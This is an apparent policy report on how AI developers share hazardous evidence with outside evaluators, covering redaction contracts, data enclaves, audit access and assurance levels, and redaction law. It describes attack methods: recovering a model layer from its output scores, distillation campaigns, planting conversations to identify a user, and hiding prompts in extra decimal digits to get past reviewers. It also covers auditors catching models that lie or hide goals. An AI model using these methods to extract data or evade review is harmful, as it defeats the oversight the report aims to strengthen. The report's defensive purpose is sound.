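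Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If no document records the decision, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo could publish only that OpenAI declined and how that affected the report. The rule helps keep gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block employees' accounts that have no written record to support them.

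The table compares how much control the company kept in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Could the company stop a conclusion? | Could evaluators reveal a redaction? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | The excerpts include no such right |
| METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post | Yes, if it depended on non-public information | METR disclosed OpenAI's power to block |
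| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Not directly, but a company could withdraw | Yes, at METR's discretion |
| METR and Redwood's summer pilot | OpenAI could redact the public summary | Not independently |
| Transluce, November 2026 | Only if it concerned an internal-only model | Yes, if it affected the conclusions |
| Apollo, November 2026 | Not for being unfavorable | Yes, including its effect |

The November terms are better for readers than those of 2025. Critics mostly objected to the limits on assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety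 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can approve the members of some teams. METR got a narrower assignment than it had proposed.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The relationships may well deepen, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

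Transluce's work was due to begin in early December, and Apollo's will continue into 2027. How OpenAI uses its right to redact will become clearer only when the two groups publish.

### A test for the contracts

These disputes suggest five things to look for in an evaluator's contract. The most basic is a short list of *permitted grounds for redaction*, which should cover personal data, instructions for causing harm, unpatched security flaws and specific trade secrets. The list shouldn't include "non-public information", because every new finding is non-public until somebody publishes it. The contract should also rule out embarrassment as a ground, as Apollo's does.

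Even a short list leaves hard cases, because a trade secret can also be the reason a model is dangerous. The evaluator therefore needs the right to say that something was removed and which conclusion it supported. Readers who don't know that evidence is missing can't discount the conclusion. In rare cases the notice itself could help an attacker, and the evaluator could then describe the removal more vaguely or wait to disclose it until the flaw is fixed.

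A deadline stops a developer from suppressing a report by reviewing it slowly. If the developer hasn't objected within, say, 30 days, the evaluator should be free to publish everything except material she knows is hazardous. Security researchers came to value such deadlines after dealing with vendors who never finished their patches. METR's one-week notice shows that a review can be much shorter. Transluce's announcement gives no deadline for OpenAI to request redactions, although OpenAI's protocols have a section on publication and disclosure periods.

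An appeal is useful only if it goes to someone who doesn't answer to the developer's managers. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees the executives, so appealing to it is better than asking the executives to judge their own redactions, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. Under Article 40, a public regulator decides. AI companies could get closer to this by letting an arbitrator whom both sides accept read the disputed passage in confidence.

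*Protection from losing access* is the hardest of the five to put in writing. Access is a bigger problem than money because it is harder to replace. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before mid-August 2026. Suppose an evaluator expects her access to lead to ten more useful reports, and thinks one harsh sentence would raise the chance of losing it from 10% to 30%. Including the sentence would mean two fewer reports on average. An honest evaluator might reasonably soften it without her readers ever knowing.

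Transluce could face this choice soon. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating for that access while it writes about the first assessment. A contract could reduce the pressure by covering several assessments from the start. It could also require a developer that ends the arrangement early to give written reasons, which the evaluator may publish. The developer's employees need similar protection, including a written list of subjects they may discuss with evaluators without asking first.

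Under such a contract, the evaluator who tested the filter would send her draft to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer might ask her to remove the 2,000-word limit, which is a security flaw, and the number of dangerous requests the filter stopped, which it calls a trade secret. She could agree to remove the limit but appeal to the arbitrator to keep the number. If the arbitrator decided that the number would help customers judge the product but wouldn't help a rival copy it, she could publish that the filter stopped only 60 of 100 dangerous requests, and that she has agreed to withhold the reason until the developer fixes the flaw.

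## Where do enclaves work for AI evidence, and where do they fail?

A good contract settles what an evaluator may publish, but she still needs somewhere to examine evidence that the developer won't release. Enclaves have provided this for census and medical records. Their clearest success with AI evidence so far also involves records of people, namely their conversations with a chatbot.

### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

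AI companies publish reports on how people use their products, but outsiders usually can't check these reports. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, study people's conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Each team wrote its own questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for. An internal tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, used Claude to answer these questions for about 250,000 conversations per team. The tool then grouped similar answers, used Claude to describe each group, and dropped groups with too few conversations or users. The teams received the description and size of each remaining group but never saw the conversations. OpenSAFELY works much the same way,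 but its users send code instead of plain-English questions.

The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. After the private run, Anthropic's staff read every group description before giving it to the teams. The staff altered or removed descriptions that explained how people had got around Claude's safeguards, and told the teams why. The shares in the table come from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

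| Team | Groups altered or removed | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's share of groups leaves out one whole question, which Anthropic withdrew because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work only to check for accuracy, risks to users' privacy, confidential company information, and information that would help people misuse Claude. It asked the teams to correct some of their descriptions of its tool. The teams were otherwise free to publish unflattering findings, and Anthropic has released the grouped results so that anyone can reanalyze them. But the company picked three teams it already knew, paid for the runs and had the final say over what data to share. The teams were independent because Anthropic allowed it, just as Meta had allowed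 the academics who worked with it to be independent.

The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo, a larger share than earlier research had suggested. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

### Mistakes that nobody can look up

Anthropic's staff refine a question many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was an imperfect substitute. Its conversations are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to the private conversations.

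Errors like these are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. In an earlier check, Anthropic found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group. An error of that size matters more for a rare category than for a common one. If 1% of conversations belong in a category and the tool wrongly adds 3% of the others, the category will look about four times its real size.

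The 3% figure also comes from questions about a conversation's topic, and the original validation didn't cover questions about Claude's behavior or the user's feelings. The Oxford team asked about both and found that people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm. But Claude rated both the warmth and the mood, so if it tended to read friendly conversations as happy ones, that could have produced some of the pattern.

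Anthropic warned the teams that Claude can also exaggerate in its descriptions. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and it will find a problem in every conversation if asked for one.

METR could partly check its results because an earlier study had recorded how long certain programming tasks took, and Claude's estimates correlated with the recorded times. The other teams had no comparable data. To check their results, a vetted outsider could read a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to it. A sample of 300 conversations would be enough to measure an error rate of 3% to within about two percentage points, though users who agree may chat differently from those who don't.

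### Could someone pick out one user?

Before publishing the groups, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept phrases from the project's own text. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group substantially.

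The attacker in the test was assumed to work only from published results. Anthropic also considered an attacker who plants conversations to influence the groups, but judged this impractical because it announces a study's dates only afterward and the planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a very large number of others.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that the audit therefore doesn't rule out their attack, in which an attacker plants conversations around one real person's to make the tool reveal her illness. They think that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn enough about a study to try it. They tested the attack on their own copy of the tool, using invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 public ones. When the copy ran on Claude models, an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could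 name the illness in 17% of cases and never named the wrong one. With another family of models, the success rate was about 65%, with almost no errors. With Claude and 100,000 conversations, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded in only 2% of cases.

The attack would probably have been very hard to carry out against the pilot itself. But it shows that a minimum group size protects Ann only if the other people in her group are real.

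A formal privacy guarantee would help. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar Google tool that has one, and Google has since used the method to study users' image requests, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Kairouz helped build Urania, so he has some stake in the comparison. In his team's tests, even a weak version of the guarantee cut the share of correct guesses with Claude models from 100% to 48%. Part of this drop came from false information, because the noise could add an illness to a group's description that nobody in the group had mentioned.

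### Why a group can leave and a prompt can't

The pilot suited an enclave because the secrets were individual conversations and no finding depended on any one of them. If Anthropic deleted one of the 250,000 conversations, no percentage would change by more than about 0.0004 percentage points. *The international data governance landscape* explains that a data holder can also protect an unusual record by leaving it out of an average or blurring the result. Most findings will still hold after either change.

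In AI safety, the unusual record is often the finding. Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts and one of them gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Leaving out that prompt would remove the only evidence that the safeguard can fail. Rewording it wouldn't help either, because a reworded prompt that still works is still dangerous, and one that doesn't work no longer shows the failure.

Statistical noise fails for the same reason. Noise that hides whether a collection contains a working prompt also makes the answer to that question unreliable. At ε = 1, the setting that limited what anyone could learn about Ann's record, a noisy yes-or-no answer can be reliable at most 73% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

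The same is true of a script that attacks hospital software, or a transcript in which a model secretly sabotages its user's work. The public results of Anthropic's pilot have a similar gap. The company removed fewer than 5% of the groups, but these included descriptions of how people get around safeguards, which are what many safety researchers would most like to see.

Some AI evidence resembles a census table. The share of dangerous requests that a filter stops, or a model's score on 150 virology questions, can leave an enclave safely because it doesn't reveal any individual request or question. A vetted outsider can also read a dangerous prompt inside the enclave, try it, and report that it works. But minimum counts and noise don't protect that prompt, so keeping it secret depends on the person who read it.

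### What fits through a 100-kilobyte limit

An enclave can limit how much data leaves each day as well as what kind. Suppose reviewers clear at most 100 kilobytes a day, about as much as a 40-page report. The table shows how long it would take to leak various secrets if nobody noticed, assuming 600 bytes for each test question and 2,000 for each model answer.

| Secret | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
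| A dangerous prompt | 300 bytes | At once, using 0.3% of a day's limit |
| A test of 150 questions | 90 kilobytes | One day |
| 1,000 of a model's answers | 2 megabytes | 20 days |
| 16 million answers | 32 gigabytes | 320,000 days, or about 880 years |
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 10 million days, or about 27,000 years |

A low limit on outgoing data therefore protects weights extremely well, as long as it covers every route out of the building. Even if a thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, taking them would still require 2.5 million days. But an engineer who is allowed to copy 10 gigabytes a day could take the whole terabyte in 100 days.

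The daily limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect a prompt. Lowering it to one kilobyte would still let three prompts out and would stop the evaluator from sending a useful report. She could also hide prompts in harmless-looking data. If she reports 1,000 measurements with two more decimal places than they need, the extra digits can carry about 830 bytes, enough for two prompts. Reviewers can prevent this by rounding the numbers, but a message hidden in the wording of a long report is harder to find.

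A researcher may be able to take a prompt out of an enclave by memorizing it. A prompt of 300 bytes is about 50 words, and people memorize longer poems. Even if she forgets the wording, she will probably remember the trick and could rebuild the prompt at home. An economist at a Census data center can also remember a confidential figure, but that figure usually concerns one firm, while a good prompt may work for anyone who uses the model.

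For small secrets, the enclave therefore relies more on vetting and penalties than on physical security, and a private enclave's penalties are weaker than a government's. The developer can still reduce the risk by letting only two or three people read the working prompt and giving everyone else the counts.

A developer's trade secrets may also be short. The number of layers in a model fits in one sentence, which helps explain why Anthropic's October agreement with METR restricts what METR can learn and publish about model architecture.

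### Copying a model through its answers

A thief can learn something about a model's weights from its answers, without stealing the weights file. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent less than $20 to recover one layer from each of two OpenAI models, apart from a mathematical scrambling that they couldn't undo.

They used a regularity in how language models choose words. A model first condenses everything it has read into a list of *h* numbers. Its last layer turns them into a score for each word or piece of a word that could come next, perhaps 32,000 scores in all:

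scores = *W* × (the *h* internal numbers)

*W* is a fixed table of weights. If *h* were 2, the scores after any third prompt would be a mixture of the scores after the first two, unless those two were nearly alike. An attacker can therefore keep sending random prompts until the new scores are all mixtures of the old ones. The attacker can then work out *h* from the number of prompts needed, and *W*, up to the scrambling, from the collected scores. In a test on an open model, the attack needed slightly more than 2,048 sets of scores to find that *h* was 2,048.

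The commercial services didn't show users all the scores, but they let users see a few and adjust others, which was enough for the researchers to work out the rest. OpenAI and Google have since made the attack harder. One layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run the model with that layer alone. But evaluators often ask for the scores, and because scores can reveal part of the model, a developer has some reason to keep them inside an enclave even when it would let the text of the answers out.

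*Distillation* trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, copying the stronger model's abilities but not its weights. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists six Chinese companies that the agencies believe have extracted billions of *tokens*, or pieces of words, from American models since late 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began by early July 2026, in which the operators manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, without breaking into any database.

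These accounts come from the companies' competitors and from a rival government, but they give a sense of the scale. At 100 kilobytes a day, an evaluator could never take out 16 million exchanges. Copying one narrow skill presumably takes far fewer, so a limit gives less protection there. If the model is already on sale, opening accounts would be easier for a thief than becoming an evaluator. The enclave therefore adds a new risk mainly for unreleased models.

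### Computing power and unplanned questions

Most economic analyses can run on an ordinary server, but a model with a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load. An enclave for testing such a model will therefore usually have to be in a data center that the developer owns or rents.

The developer then also decides how much computing the evaluator gets, which can affect what she finds. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who has enough computing for 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. With 30,000 runs, her chance is about 95%. A report that "no dangerous behavior appeared" should therefore give the number of runs.

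Sometimes more computing power or more questions can make up for a less revealing view of the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large the auditor was. Extra questions and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the inner workings in estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently, but that view was decisive in catching a developer who had swapped in the answer to a different question. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the trade-offs may differ for a commercial chatbot. Still, if a developer refuses an evaluator one kind of access, the evaluator could reasonably ask for more of another.

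A harder problem is that evaluators don't know in advance what they will need to ask. A Census researcher gets approval for a topic and mostly keeps to it, but someone trying to get past a safeguard reads the model's first refusal, changes her approach and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. Trusted hardware suits a fixed test better than this kind of search, because both sides have to agree on the program before it runs.

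The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also restricted. Goyal and colleagues point out that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and that they couldn't query the main model involved. The researchers could read about what the model had done, but they couldn't test an explanation by putting the model in a similar situation again.

Working on site with the developer's own machines solves much of this. Six METR employees work this way at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and they can follow up on a surprising result without submitting a new proposal. But few groups will get this kind of access. The developer also controls the machines, so METR has to trust that the model it tests and the records it reads are the real ones.

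### After a model is retired

Replication also requires that the tested model still be available. AI companies replace their models often, and customers lose access to an old one when the company retires it.

Annamalai and colleagues had this problem when they tested their privacy attack. The published version of Clio used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe its groups, but Anthropic had retired that model, so they had to use a newer one. Their results are good evidence about tools of this kind, but they can't show how the original would have performed.

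The problem is worse when the finding is about the model itself. Say an evaluator reports in March that a model gave dangerous help in 6 of 50 attempts, and the developer retires it in September. A skeptic who gets no dangerous help from its successor can't tell whether the developer fixed the problem or the evaluator made a mistake. This sometimes suits the developer, which can answer any criticism by saying the model is gone.

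A developer could instead preserve each model that an outside report discusses and run it for approved reviewers for perhaps five years. It would have to keep the weights, filters, instructions and settings, since changing any of these can change an answer. It could publish a hash of the whole package so that reviewers know they are testing the same system. Storage is cheap, but engineers would have to spend time keeping old software working on new chips, and somebody could steal the preserved models.

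Preserving conversations is harder to justify, because users have good reasons to want Anthropic to delete theirs. Keeping all 250,000 would make a study like the Stanford team's easier to repeat, but a second run would still sort the same conversations into somewhat different groups.

### Who can tell whether a script is dangerous?

Census reviewers can check a table by following rules, because they can count the firms behind each number. No such rule exists for a 400-line program that an evaluator wants to take out of the enclave. The program might be a harmless tool for running tests, or it might contain a working attack in a dozen routine-looking lines. Most reviewers couldn't tell which, and the specialists who could are likely to work for the developer. A cautious reviewer will refuse to release it, which is safe for the public but also keeps inconvenient evidence inside.

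Automated review doesn't look ready to replace them. Clio uses a model to check each group's description for private information. When Annamalai and colleagues ran this check on 163 descriptions from which they had correctly extracted a patient's illness, it flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. Using a more powerful model didn't help. Each description was a couple of sentences of plain English, which should be much easier to judge than code.

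A trained detector is even harder to check before release. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues built had at most 30,000 weights, few enough to export within one day's limit if each weight takes two bytes. But no reviewer can tell from those weights what the detector has memorized. The same problem is behind NIH's rule on models trained on genomes.

The enclave can avoid many of these judgments by allowing only a few kinds of output. An evaluator might send out counts, rounded percentages and yes-or-no answers to questions that both sides wrote down beforehand, while her scripts and detectors stay inside. A second vetted outsider could then run the same script inside the enclave and report whether she got the same result.

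## Which arrangement suits which kind of hazardous AI evidence?

An enclave that releases only counts and yes-or-no answers suits some AI evidence well, but it would be clumsy for a software flaw that a volunteer has to repair next week. The table matches seven kinds of evidence to the arrangement that seems to fit each best. These matches are judgments based mostly on other fields, because AI companies have tried few of them.

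| Evidence | Part to withhold | Arrangement | Custodian | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Individual conversations | Enclave that releases grouped results | The developer | Outsiders can't see which conversations the tool mislabeled |
| Scores on dangerous-capability evaluations | Usually nothing | Open publication, with hashes of the test plans published beforehand | None needed | The developer may publish only the more flattering score |
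| Test items and answer keys | The items and answers | Trusted hardware or an enclave, with a second expert checking a sample | A nonprofit or government institute | Developers may see the items and train on them |
| Incident transcripts | Attack steps that still work, and victims' data | Enclave for the full record, redacted publication for everyone else | A body independent of the developer | The developer chooses which records to hand over |
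| Deliberately unsafe research models | The weights, if the model is capable | Hosted access | The developer or a government institute | Nobody can undo a theft |
| Training details | The recipe | Reading on site | The developer | Reviewers remember what they read |
| Software flaws found by models | The method and any attack code | Embargo with a deadline | The finder, with a coordinator such as CERT/CC | Too few people to write the patches |

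### Why the pairings differ

Usage logs should stay with the developer, because a copy held elsewhere would give thieves a second target. Developers are largely free to decide whether to share results from them. The logs are probably the best evidence of harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI models, covered such harms.

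Developers can usually publish test scores, but they should include the score with safeguards switched off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers give only the score with safeguards on. A developer that won't publish can at least assure evaluators that their findings don't contradict its internal results, as OpenAI once did for METR. That assurance had some value, but METR still didn't learn what the internal results were.

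The developer shouldn't have the test questions, since it could train on them. Keeping some questions unused helps reveal a leak. Suppose an evaluator has used 100 virology questions for a year and has kept another 50, equally hard, unused. If a new model scores 80% on the old questions and 55% on the unused ones, the gap is about three times the typical chance variation, so the old questions have probably leaked.

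Different parts of an incident transcript can need different treatment. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, and the transcript shows the attack code, some patients' records, and the developer's monitoring system failing to raise an alarm for nine hours. Investigators can withhold the code until the software's maker has released a patch, and withhold the patients' records permanently. The nine-hour failure is the finding, so it should stay in the published version. If the developer deposits the full record with a custodian within days, it can't quietly remove embarrassing pages later. Pages may already be missing by then, but investigators can look for gaps by comparing the transcript with the hospital's server logs.

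Researchers sometimes build unsafe models on purpose. A *helpful-only* model has no training to refuse harmful requests, so testers can see what an attacker could do without the safeguards. Researchers train other models to hide a goal and then ask auditors to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite one such exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found the hidden goal, while a team that could only query the model did not. Withholding the weights therefore makes checking harder, and is worth doing only if the model is capable enough to be dangerous. A small model that lies about history poses little risk. Researchers could demonstrate a problem on a small model that anyone can download, then let vetted outsiders confirm it on the dangerous one.

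Training details are mostly commercial secrets, but many safety questions can be answered with only some of them. A developer might list the topics it excluded from the data, estimate how much hazardous material got past its filters, or let evaluators search the data under supervision. An evaluator could search for a pathogen's name and leave with only the number of matches. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had gone much beyond listing topics. They also warn that evaluators who work with several companies may accidentally carry know-how between them. Companies planning a merger often handle a similar problem with a *clean team*, whose members may see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest.

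### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to replace vague promises of "deep" access. At Access Level 1, evaluators can query the model, read its answers and reasoning, use helpful-only versions, and switch off the safety filters, but they can't see the model's inner workings. Level 2 adds the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. Level 3 adds a full view of the model's inner workings, along with the developer's internal test reports and transcripts.

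Even the lowest level includes hazardous evidence, since a malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage such risks with technical and legal safeguards, and that Level 2 is already feasible for them. They wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried using Level 3's full view to study a model with secret weights.

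Each of the three access levels assumes evaluators get at least 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and the levels are partly an attempt to interpret that requirement. The levels are based on what companies had made public, so actual access may have been better or worse.

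How far to trust an audit depends on more than the auditors' access. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues rate how much confidence an audit can support, including whether the auditors would notice if the company deceived them. The cost estimates for these levels are rough.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can catch | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
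| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring systems, or several parties colluding | Several million dollars a year |
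| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. They considered the two higher levels unachievable in January 2026. An auditor reviewing incident transcripts at AAL-1 mostly has to take the developer's word that the record is complete.

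The two scales also don't match. AAL-1 includes the model's raw scores for possible next words, but Charnock and colleagues' scale doesn't include next-word probabilities until Access Level 2. A developer that advertises a "level 2" review should therefore say which scale it means.

### How much access does an audit need?

Goyal and colleagues compared the benefit of seeing a model's inner workings with that of making extra queries. In their fairness task, which scores the gap between two groups from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the model always favors one group), seeing the inner workings reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the neural network acting as auditor was large enough.

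The measure for the other two tasks was AUROC, the probability that the auditor finds a randomly chosen dishonest response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the developer had swapped in the answer to a different question, auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

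The third task was to detect lies told by four openly released language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. Auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A developer worried about its secrets could therefore reveal one layer and give auditors most of the benefit, although one of the four models was an exception.

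The result is less encouraging for real audits, because the auditors were tested on the kind of lie they had trained on, told by models instructed to deceive. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 on that kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds, and extra data often made the score on new kinds slightly worse. A dangerous model might lie for reasons the training examples didn't cover, so more access wouldn't necessarily help an auditor catch it.

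### Who should hold the evidence?

The developer is the natural choice to hold weights and usage logs because it already has them. Its security may not be perfect, since Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. A bigger problem is that the developer would decide whether its own critics get access.

A government institute doesn't depend on the developer for income, can employ people with security clearances, and can often rely on criminal penalties to deter leaks. But it answers to politicians and may leave an awkward study unpublished, as NIST did with its 2024 exercise. It may also struggle to admit foreign reviewers. It would suit the most dangerous test items better than evidence that embarrasses the government.

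A nonprofit such as IBBIS can serve scientists in many countries and doesn't change leadership after an election. But its penalties are weaker than a government's, and it may depend on developers for access, or for money if it has no endowment.

Universities have experts who can serve as reviewers, but their habit of publishing makes them less suited to keeping secrets. Public-records laws and export controls can also make it harder for them to withhold results. A university might do better hosting a controlled-access facility, as many do with the Census data centers.

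Several organizations can also divide these roles. The developer of an unsafe research model could keep the weights on its own servers while a nonprofit's committee decides who may query the model and a government institute hears appeals. The developer couldn't turn away a critic, and the nonprofit would have no copy for anyone to steal. But requests would probably take longer, and a contract would have to require the developer to follow the committee's decisions.

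### What the law lets developers redact

Laws on advanced AI mostly allow similar redactions but differ on who sees the unredacted version. The table compares a state law, a voluntary code and a federal bill.

| Rule | Status | Main grounds for redaction | Who sees the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years |
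| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | The EU's AI Office, except where national security laws require redactions |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the US House | Those in SB 53, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" and, in some reports, personal information | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, and in some cases the Attorney General |

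New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would set national standards in place of differing state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety rules. The auditor would see unredacted material, but the developer could require her to read it on site and restrict her notes. The developer would then publish a redacted report. The bill is unclear about who else would see the redacted parts. One clause would require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts,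 while another would let the Under Secretary and the Attorney General see only a redacted version of the audit report.

The rules are stricter for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed verifier would judge whether their safety measures are adequate and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer draft first. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see the full version, and the developer would have to describe and justify each redaction in the public version.

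If federal officials or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to rule on it within 30 days. Evaluators' contracts with developers usually lack this kind of outside appeal. But the bill gives neither the verifier nor the public a right to request a ruling, and it exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

"Risk-prevention mechanisms" may be the most troublesome ground for redaction. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, confirms that this ground would also apply to the reports developers publish with new models. A developer could cite it to redact the percentage of dangerous requests that a filter stops. For verifiers' reports, the Under Secretary could answer that the redaction wasn't "reasonably necessary" to protect the filter.

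Redaction rules matter only when a report is required. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. The FRONTIER Act would require a confidential report within 72 hours of any "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody was hurt. That would probably have covered the break-in, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control." Only officials with a specific need to know would see the report, and Congress would get annual anonymized totals.

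### The case for classifying some of it

Some AI evidence probably belongs in the classified system. Suppose a model describes ten ways to make a nuclear weapon smaller. Few people outside weapons programs could tell which would work. Grading the answers also creates a new secret, because an attacker who saw that only the fourth was correct could ignore the other nine. A design that works today will still work in 30 years, so no embargo date would be safe. Governments already have the cleared specialists, guarded buildings and criminal penalties that such evidence requires.

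A company in the United States may not be able to choose the arrangement. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design regardless of who produces it, so a company couldn't publish the answers from a test just because it had paid for the test itself. Brundage and colleagues also expect that their highest level of audit may require security clearances.

State cyber operations are a harder case. If an intelligence agency tests whether a model can find the software flaws its spies use, publishing the test questions would reveal those flaws. But keeping the flaws secret leaves everyone else's software open to attack, just as keeping the design criteria for DES secret left other ciphers vulnerable.

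Officials can usually publish a safety conclusion even when they classify the details behind it. For example, they could announce that cleared weapons designers asked a model 80 questions, that it gave help beyond the open literature on 12 of them, and that a new filter blocked 11 of those 12 answers. Nobody could build a weapon from these numbers. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration described a filter for nuclear questions that they had developed in a similar way. Officials drew up a list of warning signs they could share with the company, and Anthropic used it to build the filter.

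The separation doesn't always work. If an agency announced that a model had found a flaw the agency was keeping secret, its targets might start looking for the flaw. The agency could instead wait until the flaw was fixed or publish a combined result for many tests.

The public would also have to take the figure of 12 on trust, as it did with the Senate's four pages on DES. To make the figure easier to trust, a second cleared team could mark the same answers independently, and officials could publish how often the two teams disagreed. The testers could also use the same procedure on an unclassified subject, such as reactor safety, and publish every question, answer and mark. If outsiders found that the markers had misjudged a tenth of those answers, they would have reason to doubt the classified score as well.
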